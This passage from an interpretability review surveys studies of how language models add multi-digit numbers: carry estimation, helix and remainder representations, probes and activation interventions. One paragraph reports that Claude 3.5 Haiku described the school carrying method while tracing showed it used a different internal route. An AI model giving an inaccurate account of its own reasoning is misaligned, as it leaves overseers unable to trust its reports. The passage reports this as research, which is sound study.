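| Estimate of the contribution from the right | Next column totals 9 or 10 | Either |
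| Next column only | Digits of the next column add up to 9 | Either |

Close-carry errors are evidence against the first two methods, but they don't distinguish between the last two. Comparing errors on two sums with the same answer would help. In 154 + 251 = 405, the tens digits add up to 10. In 147 + 258 = 405, they add up to 9 and the units supply a carry. The last two columns total 105 in both sums, so a model that estimates this total should fail equally often on each. A model that checks only the next column should always get the first digit of 154 + 251 right and often get it wrong for 147 + 258.

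### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that language models look only one column ahead when adding. They studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 sums for each number of addends.

Their rule works as follows. With k numbers, the largest possible carry is 9k/10 rounded down, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. If the digits in the next column add up to t, the carry from that column must be one of

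t/10 or (t + largest carry)/10, both rounded down.

If the smallest and largest possible carries are equal, the rule gives the right carry. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random. For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28. The units digits of four numbers can carry at most 3, so the tens total is between 28 and 31, and the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3.

More values of t are ambiguous when there are more numbers to add, so Baeumel and colleagues predicted that accuracy on the first digit would fall from 97.4% for two numbers to 87.8% for four and 54% for eleven. For two numbers, Gemma got 97.1% of first digits right, or 98.0% with a worked example in the prompt. Mistral got 94.6%, or 97.5% with an example. When the prompt included an example, both models' accuracy declined much as predicted as more numbers were added, though it was somewhat below the prediction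 on the longest sums.

The 97.4% prediction for two numbers is too high because it treats all 19 possible values of t as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. A model that guessed in those cases would be right about 95% of the time. Gemma did better than this, so the rule matches its accuracy less exactly than it first appears. For four numbers, the same correction gives 85%.

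Two smaller sets of sums make the problem clearer. In both, the tens digits add up to 9. In one, the units supply a carry, as in 246 + 155 = 401. In the other they don't, as in 256 + 142 = 398. The models got the first digit right in these proportions:

| Model | Carry from the units | No carry from the units |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma | 81% | 86% |

On sums without this ambiguity, both models got at least 99% of first digits right, so the difficulty lies in the ambiguous sums, as Baeumel and colleagues predicted. But both models must be using some information from the units, because a model that ignored them could not tell the two sets apart. If it assumed a carry 60% of the time, it would get 60% of the first set right and 40% of the second. However often it assumed a carry, the two figures would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%.

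Probes also suggest that the units digit still matters, but less than the tens digit. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, a linear probe could recover the answer's tens digit much better than its units digit. The probe's accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Where Llama-3 fails at addition depends on how it splits numbers into tokens, whatever method it uses. It writes three digits as one token, so it has to produce them all at once. Probes found all three digits in its activations, and it got every first digit right in both ambiguous sets. Six-digit numbers take two tokens, and the difficulty reappeared at the boundary between them. Accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply for sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry has to pass through a column whose digits add to 9.

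### Hidden carries inferred from wrong digits

If Mistral and Gemma estimate the contribution from the digits to the right, that would explain why they did better than guessing but still made mistakes. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for such an estimate in another model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it 10,000 sums, each of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answers one digit at a time.

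Researchers used the wrong digits in a model's answers to infer which carries it had used. If the digits in a column add up to 11 and the incoming carry is 1, the correct digit is 2. If the model writes 1 instead, it may have used a carry of 0, and if it writes 3, it may have used a carry of 2. This inference assumes that the model added the column itself correctly.

Wen and colleagues then proposed how the carry goes wrong. They call the exact contribution from the right the carry potential, Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is 1. The model's estimate of Φ contains random error with a standard deviation of σ, and the model rounds this estimate down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

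Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit to the model's off-by-one errors was σ ≈ 0.05, which gives:

| Φ | Probability of a wrong carry |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.02 | 34% |
| 1.05 | 16% |
| 1.10 | 2% |
| 1.50 | Almost 0 |

The observed error rate did peak near whole numbers and almost vanish halfway between them, and the formula explained 80% of the variation. For Baeumel and colleagues' two ambiguous sets, the formula with the same σ and random units digits predicts that a model will get about 68% of first digits right when the units supply a carry and 76% when they don't. Mistral's figures are similar. Gemma's are higher, which would be consistent with less noisy estimates, but nobody fitted σ to either model.

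Errors that peak when Φ is near a whole number do not rule out the one-column rule. With three numbers, that rule cannot determine the carry when the next column's digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, and Φ is close to a whole number in many of those cases. Averaged over many sums, the rule's errors would therefore also peak near whole numbers.

The activations in the model's last layer provide separate evidence. They form ten groups, one for each digit the model might write, and each group is subdivided by whether the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2. Activations for wrong answers tend to lie between groups. Among columns with the same sum, the activations shift smoothly with Φ, so one with a Φ of 0.9 lies closer to the "carry 1" group than one with a Φ of 0.1. This smooth shift would be unexpected if the model only chose between whole carries.

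Wen and colleagues also shifted the activations in the direction from "carry 1" towards "carry 2", which made the model write 5 instead of 4. For activations from correct answers, the digit changed after a shift of about 0.5. Activations from mistaken answers already lay near the border, and a shift of 0.1 to 0.3 was enough.

A final experiment tested the assumption that the model adds each column correctly. The researchers used one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry, then calculated the digit from the two. When they replaced the probe's carry with the true one, 96.0% of digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they replaced only the column sum. The carry is therefore the weaker part, which is consistent with the earlier evidence from the wrong digits.

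This is the clearest case in which researchers found, in a model's activations, a mechanism that could be predicted from its errors. The main limitation is that the evidence comes from the last layer, just before the output. The activations there show that the model's result contains a graded carry, but not how the earlier layers estimated it.

### Two paths to 95

A model may produce the whole answer to a short sum in one step, and the evidence for these sums points to other methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Later components combined the two results. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate such as "between 88 and 97", together with the final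 digit, identifies the answer as 95.

This is the method considered above, which combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. It needs no separate carrying step because the estimate already includes the carry.

The researchers also asked the model how it had reached the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, then carrying the 1. Both methods give 95, so the sum doesn't show which one the model used. Siegler had the same problem with children's reports of how they added, and checked them against solution times. Tracing is a similar check on the model's report, and here it contradicted that report.

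The mismatch is unsurprising because the model's training data include many human explanations of addition as well as many sums with their answers. Learning to reproduce the explanations doesn't require the method the model uses for the sums. The result applies only to answers given immediately, without written working. When a model writes out the columns before answering, the written digits become part of its input, so they can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

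### A helix or a collection of heuristics?

Two other studies from 2025 gave quite different accounts of how open models do short sums. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. One coordinate increases steadily with the number, and others trace circles with periods such as 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 57 and 7 share a point. They argued that models add by rotating around these circles, as in the Clock.

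In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that the language models they studied, mainly Llama models, do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics". They found individual neurons that responded to simple patterns, such as an operand falling within a certain range. No single neuron was reliable, but together the neurons gave the correct answer the highest score.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined how much can be concluded from finding a shape such as a helix in a model's activations. They used the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported a helix (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B). For quantities such as the units digit or the carry, they asked whether a probe can recover the quantity, whether the activations form a particular shape, whether the shape belongs to that quantity and not to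 a related one, and whether the answer depends on it.

The third question matters because the quantities in a sum are closely related. The units digits determine the carry, so a shape that seems to represent the carry might represent the digits instead. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions associated with related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the data. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

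These results don't refute the helix. Where the evidence for one shape was strongest, the best-supported shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a torus. Changing only the directions occupied by the shape also had about 61% of the effect of changing everything the probe used. But shapes that seemed to come from a related quantity affected the answer about as often as the others, so an investigator who finds a circle and shows that it affects the answer could still be wrong about what it represents.

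### One adder for numbers, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a more detailed account of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with period 12 and could answer by moving six steps round that circle.

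Researchers used interchange interventions between different kinds of question. When they copied the sum from 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 rather than 2, so the copied information still distinguished sums that lead to the same month. The first kind of swap worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly, and the second worked in more than 60% of cases.

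The swaps also showed that the model can add correctly and still give a wrong answer. It often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. In 63% of interventions on month questions that the model had got wrong, the copied result was the correct sum. In these cases, the error comes from converting the sum to a month. Outputs alone would not have distinguished this from a mistake in the addition.

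The model represents the sum itself across circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The position on each circle gives the remainder after dividing the sum by that period, so for 18 + 4 = 22 the first four remainders are 0, 2, 2 and 2. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that compute these remainders, in separate groups for different periods. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons of that type in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Without the two neurons for period 2, which distinguish odd from even sums, the model gave more weight to numbers next to the correct answer.

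Of the four adders, this is closest to the one that adds by remainders. That adder's moduli, 8 and 25, have no common factor, so together they distinguish 200 numbers, but the model's six periods all divide 100, so they distinguish only 100. The sum of 57 and 68 is 125, which has the same remainders as 25 for all six periods, so the model needs other information about size to choose between them.

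A strange result of the swaps fits this well. When the researchers copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the probability of 114 rose as well as that of 14, and 114 sometimes ranked first. For each of the six periods, 14 and 114 leave the same remainder. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because those sums are always small. If so, we would expect an error of exactly 100, just as our remainder adder was off by exactly 200 when the sums became too large.

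Sutter and colleagues searched the same model for a carry and found a direction that seemed to control it but that the model hardly relied on. This also makes sense if the model adds with remainders, because that method doesn't require computing a carry as a separate step.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found a similar division of labour in the older Llama-3-8B, which gets about 99% of three-digit sums right. Up to layer 16, earlier tokens hold the information that determines the answer. From layer 17 on, replacing the activations at the last token with those from another sum always produced the other sum's answer. Yan could also change a single digit of the answer, such as turning 423 into 453. But the direction in activation space that changed a tens digit depended on the hundreds digit, and a direction learned in one context failed in another until Yan rotated it.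 This rotation would be necessary if the model stored numbers on circles, because adding a fixed amount to every number turns the whole circle, but not if it stored each column separately.

### Changing the question from the inside

Some interventions change the answer in a precisely predictable way and still reveal little about the method. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b represents expressions such as −2 + 3 × −4. They propose that its activations combine "fillers", such as the number 3, with "roles", such as being the first number in the multiplication. If f is the list of numbers for a filler and r the list for its role, their formula for the activations is

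W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, and W and b convert the total into the model's format. The researchers fitted the formula to the activations using a method they call DISCOVER. Replacing the model's activations for the expression with the formula's values in every layer lowered accuracy on arithmetic by only about 2.4 percentage points.

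The formula also shows how to edit an expression. To change the 3 into an 8, they subtracted the term for 3 in its role and added the term for 8 in the same role. This should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time, and so did swapping the positions of two numbers.

This is strong evidence that the model keeps track of which number goes where. It doesn't show which method of addition the model uses, because any method would respond to a changed input in the same way. The replacement experiment is a little more informative about the calculation. The formula adds up a separate contribution from each symbol and has no term for the product of 3 and −4. Since the model could still answer from the formula's values, it probably does most of the multiplying at later tokens.

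The format of a problem can also affect which parts of a model help solve it. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same problems in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format, the researchers identified the 1% of units that contributed most to the answer. English shared the most units with numerals, but these made up only about 14.5% of all the units in either set. Models with more overlap tended to do better in English, and models almost always got a problem in words wrong when it hardly engaged the units for numerals.

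These results need not conflict with the finding that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 13 models, adds months and numbers using the same neurons. One percent of such a model is thousands of units, many of which may process the words. Two sets of that size can differ greatly and still share 28 neurons. De Varda and colleagues also say that their method doesn't show what the units compute. Someone who identifies a model's algorithm for "57 + 68" should still check whether it applies to "fifty-seven plus sixty-eight".

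### How the accounts fit together

For short sums in Llama models, the accounts of how the models add are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to odd sums looks like a heuristic on its own, but as part of a group of neurons with the same period, it is one step in adding remainders. The model stores those remainders on the circles of the helix. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, but its two paths would fit a similar scheme, since short periods determine the last digit and long ones the approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim that models add by rotating around the circles is harder to assess, because it concerns how neurons combine two numbers, and different calculations can end at the same point on a circle.

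The details don't carry over to every model. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for the directions that control answers to two-digit problems in Gemma4-12B. Those most closely aligned with circles accounted for only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma4 also uses different directions for sums in text and in pictures. Directions learned from one format had only 53.2% of their usual effect on the same operation in the other. Rotating and rescaling them raised this to 91.4%.

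Gemma4 writes one digit at a time, and Juan and colleagues found that it already holds the second digit while it writes the first. They replaced the stored number with another that had the same first digit, such as 57 with 52, changing only directions that don't affect the next digit to be written. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to match the new number in 77.6% of cases. This is consistent with the idea that models look mainly one column ahead, because a two-digit answer has only one column after the first. Testing that idea would require longer answers.

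Differences in number length and tokenization explain much of the remaining disagreement. Feucht and colleagues and Yan studied answers that fit in one token. Baeumel and colleagues and Wen and colleagues studied answers that span several tokens, where the model has to output the first digits before computing the rest. Both pairs of studies could be right even about a single model, which might use remainders within a token and estimate the carry between tokens. Llama-3's difficulty with six-digit sums fits this combination but doesn't establish it.

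Such a mixture would also be a reason to doubt that a model has only one algorithm for addition. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe language models as collections of parallel mechanisms that differ in reliability and can reinforce or override one another. On this view, a model may give a wrong answer because a poor mechanism outweighed a sound one. The errors would then identify the mechanism that failed, which may not be the one that produces the correct answers.

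The graded carry is a plausible explanation for the errors in Bie and colleagues' study, but it still needs testing. It accounts for the errors' concentration at totals of 9 and 10, their direction and their apparent independence, but Wen and colleagues found it in a much smaller model adding three numbers. Gemma 3 27B would be good to examine next, because its weights are public and its errors fitted the independent-error model best. Anyone who can query the closed models could compare their answers to sums like 154 + 251 and 147 + 258, but with numbers long enough to produce mistakes.
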